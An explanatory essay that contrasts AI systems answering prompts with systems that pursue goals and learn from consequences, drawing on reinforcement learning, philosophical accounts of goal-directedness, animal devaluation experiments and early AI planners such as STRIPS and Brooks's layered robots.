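# From AI Systems That Answer Prompts to AI Systems That Pursue Goals and Learn from Consequences

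## Answering a prompt and pursuing a goal

Artificial intelligence systems differ in how they handle the results of their own outputs. A prompt-response system produces an output for each request without taking into account what the output leads to, as when a chatbot drafts an email and stops. A goal-pursuing system chooses and adjusts its actions over several steps to bring about a particular result, as when a program keeps editing a piece of software until the tests pass. Some systems also learn from consequences, meaning that the results of their earlier actions change how they behave later, without anyone telling them the correct action. Goal pursuit and learning from consequences often appear together, but a system can have either one without the other.

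*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is an essay by two researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They imagine a user who asks for help with Spanish and a system that uses the user's exam results as its score. Suppose the exam is twelve weeks away, the system gives one lesson every evening, and there are two ways to build it.

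One version gives the lesson that the learner would rate highest tonight. If the learner enjoys restaurant dialogues, it gives a lot of them. The other version chooses lessons by their expected effect on the exam. It may spend a week on irregular past tenses, which the learner dislikes and mostly gets wrong, because half the exam depends on them. Silver and Sutton point out that a single step of this kind may bring no immediate benefit, or even do some short-term harm, and still contribute to the long-term result.

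Most of the vocabulary for describing the two tutors comes from *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that a system uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Here the action is a lesson. The environment is everything outside the tutor that its actions can affect and that supplies its observations, here mainly the learner. Observations are what the tutor receives from the environment, such as right and wrong answers, the time each one took, or a message asking what "por" means. A reward is a number that scores an outcome without identifying the right action. An exam mark of 71 is a reward, whereas a teacher's note that lesson 30 should have covered the subjunctive is a correction. The return is the total of the rewards that follow an action, usually with less weight on the later ones. An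 episode is one run of interaction from start to end, after which a new run starts afresh. Here an episode is the twelve weeks from first lesson to exam, and the next one has a new learner.

These parts form a loop. The tutor observes the learner's answers, and its policy picks a lesson. The lesson changes what the learner knows (and perhaps how willing the learner is to come back tomorrow), the next evening's answers reflect the change, and the policy picks again. The exam tutor goes through this loop eighty-four times with a reward of zero each time, then receives a single mark at the end. The other tutor goes through the same loop but receives a rating every evening, and it picks each lesson only for its effect on that evening's rating. Sutton and Barto call a system that takes only immediate reward into account "myopic".

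*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor close to the exam version. The researchers built it for Python programming and tested it in a five-month course at ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same course material and the same chatbot for questions and hints. The researchers randomly assigned students to practice problems either in a fixed order, from easy to hard, or in an order the tutor chose. The tutor continually updated its estimate of each student's mastery, based partly on how many serious attempts a problem took and partly on the student's conversations with the chatbot. Before each problem, it simulated many possible sequences of difficulty levels, picked the one with the best predicted performance, and set a problem at the first level in that sequence. After the student worked on that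 problem, the tutor used the result to repeat the calculation.

Among the 770 students in the analysis, those whose tutor chose the order of problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written final exam, taken without AI help, than those given a fixed order. This is decent evidence for adjusting the order to the student. It is weaker evidence for planning ahead, because the fixed order involved neither, and a tutor that adjusted without planning might have produced some of the same gain. The exam came after the last problem, so the tutor couldn't use its results to choose problems and used its own estimate of mastery as the goal instead.

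### Four questions behind "reactive" and "agentic"

People would ordinarily call the chatbot in that trial reactive and the system that chose problems agentic. Red Hat's *Agentic AI vs. generative AI*, a software company's guide for customers, advises readers to "think of agentic AI as proactive and gen AI as reactive", where "gen AI" means a program that produces text or images in response to a prompt. The guide describes agentic AI as working with little oversight, using outside tools, setting and completing goals, and adapting to new conditions.

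Red Hat's own example shows only part of what the word covers. A sales representative marks a customer, Maria Wang, for follow-up. Two business days later, the system fetches her details, has a language model draft an email, and shows the draft to the representative, who can return it for another try. The system then sends the email and updates the customer record. Nothing in this sequence checks whether Maria answers, so the system would do the same if she never did. It has tools and acts without a new prompt, but it hardly adjusts its actions to get a sale.

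The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* instead distinguishes an AI agent, a system that perceives and acts with some autonomy to achieve specific goals, from "agentic AI", which generally means several such agents that coordinate over long periods with minimal supervision. A single coding agent, however persistent, would not count as agentic AI under this definition. Both accounts mention adapting, but neither makes clear whether that means choosing differently in new circumstances or being changed by experience.

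"Reactive" is also ambiguous, because AI researchers in the 1980s and 1990s used it for systems that chose each action from their current input by fixed rules, without planning. Such a system could be a robot that interacts constantly with its surroundings, unlike a chatbot that waits for a question. "Prompt-response system" is a less ambiguous name for the chatbot.

Four narrower questions sort these systems better:

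- Do the system's outputs affect its later inputs?
- Does it steer by results?
- Do results change the system itself?
- How far ahead do results count?

A model's outputs can affect its later inputs even when nobody designed the system to work that way. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), each new input in an ordinary chat contains the user's latest message and the retained conversation, so every reply shapes the turns that follow. The usual training on human preferences leaves out this effect. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), another survey, describes that training as a series of one-step episodes, each of which begins with a single prompt and ends after one response.

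Steering by results requires a loop in which something compares what happened with a target and chooses the next action accordingly. In *COBALT* (2026), a method for training language models to write code, the model writes a program, the environment runs it on a set of tests and returns one that failed, and the model revises the program. In a plain chat, the person makes the comparison. For example, someone follows a chatbot's recipe, finds the cake dry and complains, and the chatbot answers the complaint as it would any other message. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar contrast, noting that language models that answer a single turn neither maintain persistent goals nor act directly on outside systems.

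People use "adapting" for both steering and a change in the system itself, so the two are easy to confuse. A rough way to tell them apart is to wipe the record of the episode and present the same starting situation again. Suppose a coding agent with fixed weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) corrects a mistake on Monday after reading a failed test. On Tuesday, with no record of Monday, it is as likely as before to make the same mistake. Silver and Sutton use a broader standard, under which a system can adapt through changes to its weights or "in-context", through feedback it reads while it works. By that standard, the agent did learn on Monday, for as long as the record lasted. Both usages are reasonable if the writer says how long the change lasts. Silver and Sutton also observe that in language-based AI, little or nothing typically carries over from one episode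 to the next.

Two systems can be nearly identical except for their horizon, which is how far ahead they count results. Sutton and Barto describe a comparison of two such programs by Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh at the software company Adobe. Both programs learned from bank customer records which offer to show a visitor to the bank's website, but one was designed to get an immediate click and the other to get clicks over repeated visits. To sell a car, the first approach might offer a discount for buying immediately and repeat that offer if the visitor returned. The second might describe the financing first, then praise the service department, and save the discount for a later visit. On recorded visits to a bank's site, the first program did better on clicks per visit and the second on clicks per visitor, so the better choice depends on which measure the bank cares about.

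In conversation, too, *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) notes that training from human feedback typically rewards individual replies rather than the quality of the whole exchange. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that replies can each score well and still lead to a poor final result. For example, a chatbot can write a good introduction and a good conclusion to an article that is incoherent as a whole. They trained a model by rewarding each reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation, with a second language model playing the user. On a document-editing task, this worked better than rewarding the immediate reply alone. In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

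### Five systems compared

The table applies the four questions to a thermostat, a finished chess program, a program that learns which advertisement gets clicks, a plain chatbot, and a coding agent with fixed weights.

| System | Do outputs affect later inputs? | Does it steer by results? | Do results change the system itself? | How far ahead do results count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes: the heating warms the air it measures | Yes: it switches off at the target temperature | No | Not at all; only the present reading counts |
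| Finished chess program | Yes: each move changes the board | Yes: it chooses again after every reply | No | Toward the end of the game, as far as its search and its scoring of positions allow |
| Advertisement chooser | Yes, since visitors come back, but its method ignores this | Not within a visit | Yes: clicks change which advertisements it shows | One click |
| Plain chatbot | Yes: its replies join the conversation | Only through what the user types | Not in use | Usually one reply |
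| Coding agent with fixed weights | Yes: it sees what its code did | Yes: it revises after a failed test | Not in use, beyond the record of the current task | Often to the end of the task, depending on its training |

A thermostat controls temperature without foresight or learning, and philosophers disagree over whether it has a goal. Such devices are often parts of more complex systems. Sutton and Barto describe a vat of bacteria in which a learning program chooses target temperatures and stirring rates, while simpler controllers switch the heaters and motors to reach them. Questions about foresight, learning and goals would have different answers for the whole machine than for its parts, so one has to say which system they are about.

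A finished chess program tries to win each game but doesn't learn from the result, though it may have learned a great deal beforehand. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind, played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days, then beat an earlier champion version in all 100 games of a match. Once its weights are fixed, such a program can still plan within each game, but it could lose a hundred games and approach the next one just as it approached the first.

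The advertisement chooser, by contrast, learns from consequences but does not pursue a long-range goal. Li, Chu, Langford and Schapire, in work that Sutton and Barto also describe, used a program of this type to pick the top news story on Yahoo's front page. Its click rate was 12.5% higher than that of a learning method that ignored who the visitor was. The program learns from consequences in the full sense, since nobody tells it which story is right and the clicks alter its later choices. But it treats each visit as if a new person had arrived, and would never give up a click today to gain three next week. Sutton's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* names trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two main distinguishing features of reinforcement learning. The advertisement chooser has only the first. Because reinforcement learning researchers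 mostly study systems that have both, the field's textbooks may have helped to make learning and long-range pursuit look like one property.

The coding agent is the hardest of the five to classify, because the answer depends on whether one considers it during or after training. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how one such agent learned. During training, the model made ten complete attempts at each software problem, and the training process scored each attempt, with a deduction for exceeding a set number of steps. The agent therefore learned from consequences over whole tasks. After training, it solved 39.0% of its test problems when allowed one attempt and 58.4% when allowed ten. The extra attempts helped by giving it more chances to find a solution, which did not require learning between attempts.

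An agent can work through many steps without having been trained to look many steps ahead. *COBALT* trains the model to make each revision of a program as good as possible by itself, on the grounds that one good revision can repair a bad program whatever came before it. The resulting agent still reads test results and tries again, even though its training scored only the next program.

Learning can also resume after the weights are fixed, through changes to the software around the model. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft added a tool that takes records of agents at work, together with experts' annotations and evaluations, and proposes changes to an agent's instructions, its skills or the choice of model. If a company adopts those changes, the agent may well avoid repeating an earlier mistake, even with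 the same model and weights.

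## When a machine counts as pursuing a goal

Whether a thermostat has a goal depends on what counts as a goal. In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics required a certain kind of feedback. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later required only that describing a thing as having goals predicts its behaviour well. In 2022, a group of AI researchers asked how a system would have behaved if its actions had had different effects. Psychologists who study animals ask whether an action stops once its outcome loses its value. These tests give different answers for ordinary cases, including the thermostat.

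### Purpose as feedback

The feedback account comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an essay by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer. Pickering relates in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had tried during the war to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that used tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one. In gunnery, that is the gap between the aircraft and the exploding shells. Rosenblueth brought the conviction that the same analysis applies to machines, animals and people.

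The essay leaves aside a thing's internal structure and looks only at its inputs and outputs. It defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings that an outsider could detect. This definition covers nearly everything, so Rosenblueth and colleagues sort behaviour by a series of divisions.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy for its own output. It is passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone, or stays outside while the thing controls it, as with a bird soaring on the wind. Only active behaviour is divided further. Awkwardly, a hawk soaring over a field in search of voles would therefore count as passive, and the question of its purpose would never come up. A thermostat by itself would also count as passive, since it controls a heater's energy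 without supplying any, though the thermostat and heater together would count as active.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as aiming at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful either, even though somebody built it for a purpose and it runs in perfect order, because it moves toward no final condition. Nor is a gun's, since its owner can use it for a purpose but can equally well fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does behave purposefully, because hitting the target is part of how it works. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that this definition was vague, even "operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept for a physiological reason: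 someone who decides to take a drink of water selects the purpose of getting the glass to the mouth, not which muscles to contract or in what order.

The essay then divides purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. With negative feedback, a thing's current distance from its goal controls what it does, so that signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise go too far. Positive feedback adds to the input instead, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to adjust to anything it sees during the strike, so the essay classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. The essay also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are consistent only if the signals may arrive before the movement starts, since the snake watches the frog to aim but cannot correct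 the strike once it begins.

Feedback can also make behaviour worse. If a machine chasing a moving light overshoots, it may correct too strongly and overshoot further on the other side, with the swings growing until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. These patients show no obvious problem at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, it swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback.

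The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba moves toward the source it reacts to and shows no sign of anticipating where a moving source will go. A cat that runs to where the mouse will be is making a first-order prediction, because it only has to foresee the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow requires a higher order still. An animal's senses limit what it can predict. According to the essay, a bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because smell gives it information about distance but not time.

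Under the 1943 scheme, a machine can pursue a goal without learning from consequences. A torpedo can belong to one of the scheme's higher classes even if its rules never change, and Rosenblueth and colleagues expected that a robot built in their day to behave like an animal would have only rudimentary learning and memory.

The scheme also resolved an old problem with teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, which had seemed to make a future event cause a present one. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, explains that in a feedback loop present causes have present effects, and the causation runs in a circle. It traces feedback to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. He needed a steady flow of water for a water clock, so he kept the water in the supply vessel at a constant level with a float valve much like the one in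 a toilet tank. By the 1943 standard, the valve has a purpose even though the clock as a whole does not.

### Goals that nobody reaches

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost all of this. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) points out that under the essay's definition a still object "behaves" if other things move around it. His more damaging objection concerns searches for things that do not exist. The 1943 definition makes a goal a relation to another object or event, but someone who feels around in a drawer for matches clearly has a purpose even if the drawer contains none. In that case, there is no object for the hand to reach and no signal from it to correct the search. One could say that the searcher has an idea of the matches, but the essay's method was supposed to explain purpose without referring to anything inside the searcher's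 head.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything they had written. They described a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls steered the car instead of a human driver. They also distinguished a machine's purpose from its maker's, since a weapon might home in on innocent people even though its designer never intended it to. Both examples work well against the view that only a person can supply a purpose. Neither helps with the matches, because the target is present in both examples and the matches are not. Taylor went on to connect purpose with desire and belief.

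Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, took up the problem of unreached goals in 1959 and again in a 1963 book. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The fact that the cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared isn't enough to make it true that the cat is waiting for a mouse, because it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and it wasn't crouching there for cream.

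The answer can also fail to count a system as having a goal when it does have one. Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would put down some salmon the moment one came out. The cat would then leave the mouse alone, even though it had been waiting for one. One could add "unless something interferes", but nobody can list every possible interference, and if "interference" means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes empty. Tugby does not say that a repair is impossible, but because past attempts have failed, he explores the view that some systems have a real property, goal-directedness, that explains their behaviour and does not reduce to it.

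AI researchers face a problem closely related to Scheffler's. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), they have trouble distinguishing a goal from a more specific version of it, whether they look for goals in a model's behaviour or in its internal states. For example, if every coin in a maze is gold, an agent seeking coins will behave exactly like one seeking gold coins.

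### The marble in the bowl

Philosophers who followed the 1943 essay mostly tried to define goal pursuit by patterns of behaviour, whatever mechanism produced them. Tugby's book *Teleology* sets out the best-known version, Ernest Nagel's, which has two conditions. A system is plastic if it can reach the same outcome by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise prevent that outcome. A hunting falcon meets both conditions, since it heads for its prey from wherever it starts and changes course when the prey runs.

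A marble in a bowl also meets Nagel's two conditions, because it rolls back to the bottom whichever way one pushes it. The 1943 scheme can exclude the marble at its first division, since the marble supplies none of the energy, but Nagel's conditions don't involve energy.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau reviews attempts to define goal pursuit so that a marble settling in a bowl doesn't count. One proposal requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. Bedau answers that a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with temperature meets this requirement, since gravity and temperature are independent, yet the pendulum has no goal. Another proposal requires two independent forces that restore the system to its goal, which he meets by giving the pendulum a steel bob and placing a magnet underneath. Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbance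 and correction must come from how the system is put together, not from the laws of nature alone. His example was the Watt governor on a steam engine, a pair of spinning balls that swing outward as the engine speeds up and so reduce the flow of steam. Disconnecting the governor stops the correction, but Bedau replies that smashing the bowl also stops the marble from coming back. He concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value.

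One could instead say that the marble does pursue a goal, but to a very small degree. *Teleology* treats this as a serious option, since systems differ in the range of disturbances they can compensate for. Nagel worried that "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly everything and so be uninformative. His worry is fair if we only call a system goal-directed, but less so if we also describe the range of disturbances it can compensate for. For example, it is informative to learn that a coding agent recovers from a failed test but gives up when a file is missing, and engineers can measure this without settling whether the agent "really" has a goal.

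### The intentional stance

Bedau also considers the reply that goals depend partly on the observer, so that the pendulum lacks a goal because nobody cares where it ends up. He rejects this reply, partly because it would make goal-directed systems depend on the existence of humans. Dennett's account also gives the observer a role, but it relies on how well the observer can predict the system's behavior, regardless of whether the observer cares about the outcome.

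In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. One can work from its material state and the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that it will work as its designer meant it to, as people do with alarm clocks (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent (the intentional stance). Taking the intentional stance means working out what the thing ought to believe and want given its situation, then predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. A person in the middle of a game against a good chess program has no hope of predicting its moves from the first two stances, and does much better by assuming that the program wants to win and will find the strong move. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour one can reliably and extensively predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the full sense, and there is no further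 fact about whether it "truly" has them.

This handles the unreached goals rather well. The person at the drawer wants a match and believes there are some inside, so we can predict that the search will go on for a while even if there are none. The cat's behavior is a little easier to explain too. A sensible cat that wanted cream would have no reason to wait at a mousehole, so we can explain the crouching by saying that the cat wants a mouse rather than cream.

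Dennett was willing to count a thermostat as a minimal case of a machine with beliefs and goals. Saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder predicts that the heating will come on, but this has almost no advantage over describing the switch, which predicts the same thing about as briefly. He thought that if one kept adding sensors and ways of acting, talk of beliefs would gradually become more useful and harder to replace, with no particular point at which real belief began. He excluded a lectern, because saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is in the best possible place predicts nothing one didn't already know.

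The main doubt is whether successful prediction shows that a system has a goal. *Goal attributions in biology* suggests that statements about organisms' goals might be literally true, might reflect a habit of seeing human traits everywhere, or might be useful without being literally true. Dennett held that the patterns in behaviour are real and that having a goal requires nothing more. This won't satisfy anyone who wants to know what mechanism produces the behaviour, and they have some reason to object, because two systems can be equally predictable today but behave differently when circumstances change. Both remaining tests involve changing the circumstances.

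### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The idea is that a system that acts to produce an effect should act differently if a different action produced that effect.

Suppose the advertisement chooser, the program that learns which item gets clicks, can choose item A, which 6 in 100 visitors click, or item B, which 3 in 100 click. It learns to choose A. If a wiring fault had swapped the two from the start, so that choosing A showed B and choosing B showed A, choosing B would have brought more clicks and the program would have learned to choose B. It counts as an agent because its policy depends on what its choices do. A page that follows an editor's fixed instruction to choose A is not an agent, because it would choose A under either wiring,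 even though it looks identical to the trained program under the normal wiring.

This definition classifies the torpedo differently from the 1943 one. If someone connected the torpedo's rudder backwards, it would turn away from the target, and as the error grew it would turn even further away. It constantly corrects its course but never changes the rule it uses to do so. Similarly, a heating thermostat connected to a cooler by mistake would keep cooling a cold room. An engineer who had known about the reversed rudder, however, would have designed the steering the other way round. The engineer and torpedo together do adapt, so whether one calls the torpedo an agent depends on whether one includes the process that produced it. The same question arises for any AI system that stops learning when its training ends.

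A system can adapt in this sense without learning from experience. A chess program with fixed weights that searches through possible moves will choose different moves if someone changes how the knight moves and enters the new rule into the search. The definition also doesn't require a long horizon, since the advertisement chooser meets it while looking only one click ahead.

The test is hard to apply in practice because it depends on what the policy would have been under different conditions. Finding that out for a trained system may require changing the environment and training the system again.

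### If the outcome loses its value

Psychologists instead leave the effect of the action alone and make the outcome unpleasant. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes the standard experiment, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely for 15 minutes, and injected one group with lithium chloride to cause nausea. They ran three such sessions, and in the last one the injected rats ate none of the pellets. A day later the experimenters put the lever back but left it disconnected, so pressing it produced nothing. The injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start.

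Disconnecting the lever mattered because, if pressing had still delivered pellets, the injected rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Instead, they had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked, so they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets make them ill. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it passes this test, and a habit if it continues regardless of the outcome's current value.

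An animal's behavior can change from goal-directed to habitual with practice. In a 1982 experiment that Sutton and Barto also describe, Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets by pressing a lever and others 500 before making the pellets sickening. Until then, both groups had appeared to be doing the same thing for the same food. Afterward, the rats with less practice pressed much less, while those with more practice hardly changed how much they pressed.

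Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, matched this contrast to two kinds of reinforcement learning. A learner with a model of the world stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and uses both to work out the best action when it needs one. A learner without a model stores only a value for each action, based on the rewards that followed it in the past. Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to a rat before the injections and −5 after them. The first kind of learner knows that pressing brings a pellet and that a pellet is now worth −5, so it stops pressing. The second kind still has a value of 10 stored for pressing, which won't change until pressing itself turns out badly.

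They proposed that the brain runs both systems and follows whichever is less uncertain at the time. Working things out from a model makes good use of a little experience, so the brain tends to rely on it early on. Stored numbers take many trials to become reliable, but they avoid the errors that build up in a long calculation, so the brain tends to rely on them after a lot of practice in a stable setting. This explains the difference between the 100-press and 500-press rats.

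The evidence from people is much weaker. In a 2009 study by Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, volunteers learned to press buttons for snacks and then ate their fill of one snack. Those who had trained for one day cut back on pressing for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) described five experiments that tried to produce habits in people through longer training, and all five failed. People surely have habits, but these failures cast doubt on whether a few extra days of practice in a laboratory will reliably create one that this test can detect. Volunteers in an experiment may pay too much attention to act out of habit.

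The test is useful for machines because it can distinguish between systems that pass the causal test. If an advertiser stops paying for clicks on item A, a chooser that has stored only a number for each item will keep showing A until new results lower that number, much like the well-practised rat. A table of responses that a planner worked out in advance would fail in the same way, however much foresight went into it. The test also helps somewhat with Scheffler's cat, since one could make mice sickening to one cat and cream sickening to another, then see which cat stops waiting at the mousehole.

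### Eight cases

In the table, the thermostat includes its heater, but neither the thermostat nor the torpedo includes the engineers who designed it. Several of the answers are judgements that a defender of the definition might dispute.

| Case | Feedback (1943) | Intentional stance | Causal definition | Devaluation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | No: no final condition | No: its design predicts it well enough | No | No |
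| Marble in a bowl | No: it supplies no energy (Nagel's two conditions admit it) | No: physics is simpler | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, without prediction | Barely | No: it would go on cooling a cold room | No: it keeps to its setting |
| Target-seeking torpedo | Yes | Yes, while it works properly | No: a reversed rudder defeats it | No |
| Striking snake | Purposeful, but without feedback during the strike | Yes | Yes, if it would learn to strike differently | Unclear without an experiment |
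| Advertisement chooser | Doubtful: it seeks more clicks, with no final condition | Yes | Yes | No: it needs new results first |
| Rat after 100 rewarded presses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rat after 500 rewarded presses | Yes | Yes, until the food turns bad | Yes, given time to relearn | No |

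## Planners and reactive systems in AI before 1995

The torpedo in the 1943 essay contains no description of its goal. By contrast, for almost thirty years, early AI researchers mostly wrote programs that started from an explicit statement of a goal and searched for a series of actions that would achieve it. In the mid-1980s, several researchers turned against this approach, and "reactive" became a name for their alternative.

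### Working back from the goal

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) describes the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon that uses means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that would reduce it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a smaller goal, and the program applies the same method to that. A person who wants to hang a picture reasons in the same way. Hanging the picture requires a nail in the wall, driving the nail requires a hammer, and the hammer is in the shed, so the first step is to walk to the shed.

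The University of Texas' *Problems with GPS* describes several of the method's obvious weaknesses. The difference between the current state and the goal can be a poor guide. In chess, for example, knowing that the goal is checkmate doesn't help a player choose an opening move. Achieving one subgoal can also undo a more important one. GPS stored a complete description of the world at every step, which limited it to small problems.

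Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson adapted means-ends analysis for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that the robot was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator that rolled between rooms and pushed boxes, and that its camera shook so much that people called it Shakey. For each action, their planning program, STRIPS, stored what must be true beforehand, which facts the action deletes and which facts it adds.

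Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, work through a small example. The robot is at place a, box B is at b and box C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. There are two actions:

- Going from x to y requires the robot to be at x. It deletes "robot at x" and adds "robot at y".
- Pushing a box from x to y requires both the robot and the box to be at x. It deletes both facts and adds that both are at y.

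STRIPS starts with C, which is in the wrong place. Pushing C would fix this, but the robot must be at c to do it, so STRIPS makes getting there a subgoal, which the robot can achieve by going from a to c. STRIPS leaves the destination of the push open and turns to B, which the robot can push only from b. Because pushing C also moves the robot, STRIPS then chooses b as the destination, so the robot ends up next to B without a separate trip.

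| Step | Robot | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | c |
| Go from a to c | c | b | c |
| Push C from c to b | b | b | b |
| Push B from b to k | k | k | b |

The lists of deletions and additions were also a way around the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged. An earlier planner by Cordell Green needed a separate statement that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves, and the program might have to prove this again after every step. STRIPS assumes that any fact not on an action's lists stays true.

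### Plans in a changing world

Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged in their retrospective that STRIPS allowed only one action at a time, treated actions as instantaneous, and assumed that nothing changed except through the plan. The last assumption is safe on paper, but in a real room people may also move the boxes. When Shakey carried out a plan, the result often differed from the predicted one.

They therefore added an execution monitor. For each step, it works out which facts must hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before the last push in the example, the robot and B must both be at b, and C must be somewhere other than c. After every action, the monitor checks whether the goal already holds, then works backward through the plan, checking the facts needed for each step. The robot resumes from the first point where the required facts hold. If a push fails to shift C and leaves the robot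 beside it, the robot tries the push again. If someone has carried B to another room, no point in the plan matches and STRIPS has to make a new plan.

Shakey therefore adjusted its actions according to their results, so it is unfair to describe the early planners as blind. But these adjustments depended on an accurate model of the world and enough time to plan. The monitor treated all sensor readings as correct, and it reused old plans when it could because Fikes and Nilsson assumed that replanning took a lot of computation. If making a plan takes a minute and people move something important every thirty seconds, each new plan will be out of date by the time it is finished.

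Chapman recalls in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that in 1985 he and several other researchers independently concluded that activity does not require plans, and that plans may not even be useful for it. Chapman, then a graduate student at MIT, had already argued that STRIPS-style planning was computationally infeasible.

### Robots without plans

Rodney Brooks, who led MIT's mobile robot group, was the best-known of the reformers. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that senses the right things often enough hardly needs an internal copy of it.

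Brooks built robots in layers, each of which connected sensing to action by itself. The first robot, Allen, had three layers, and the lowest kept it from hitting things. Allen treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object. The push weakened with the square of the distance, so an object one metre away pushed four times as hard as one two metres away. The robot added up these pushes and moved in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped it if something was right in front. With only this layer, Allen would stay in the middle of a room until someone approached and then move quickly away.

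The second layer made Allen wander by choosing a random heading about every ten seconds and adding it to the pushes away from obstacles. The third made the robot look for distant places and steer toward them, replacing the random heading with its own. Avoiding obstacles still bent the robot's path, so this layer measured how far the robot had travelled and corrected its heading.

In most of Brooks's robots, a higher layer could take over a lower layer's connection by sending its own messages. Each message held control for only two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds, so the higher layer had to keep sending them. When it stopped, the lower layer's signals got through again, so the robot could still avoid a wall.

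Herbert, a later robot, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its modules did not communicate with each other. A laser system lined the robot up with a can, and the arm started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers, and once it had gripped an object, the arm pulled back. Herbert would therefore take a can that a person handed to it, although nobody had programmed it to do so. Brooks described the robots' apparently goal-directed behaviour as the product of simpler behaviours that were not goal-directed.

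Herbert is good evidence that a machine can do a useful, many-step task without a central plan. But it was very unreliable, and by the late 1990s no robot built in the same way had matched its abilities, which makes it poor evidence that the method scales.

Brooks's approach also left room for some representation and planning. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes a later clarification in which Brooks ruled out explicit representations of goals inside the machine but allowed partial models of the world. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, an early outline of his approach, listed making and carrying out plans as the seventh of eight levels of competence. Toto, another robot from his laboratory, built a map in which each landmark was a small active process linked to its neighbours. A person chose a destination by pressing a button, and a signal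 spread from that place through the links to guide the robot. A destination that anyone can change with a button seems to be an explicit goal, even if no central planner uses it.

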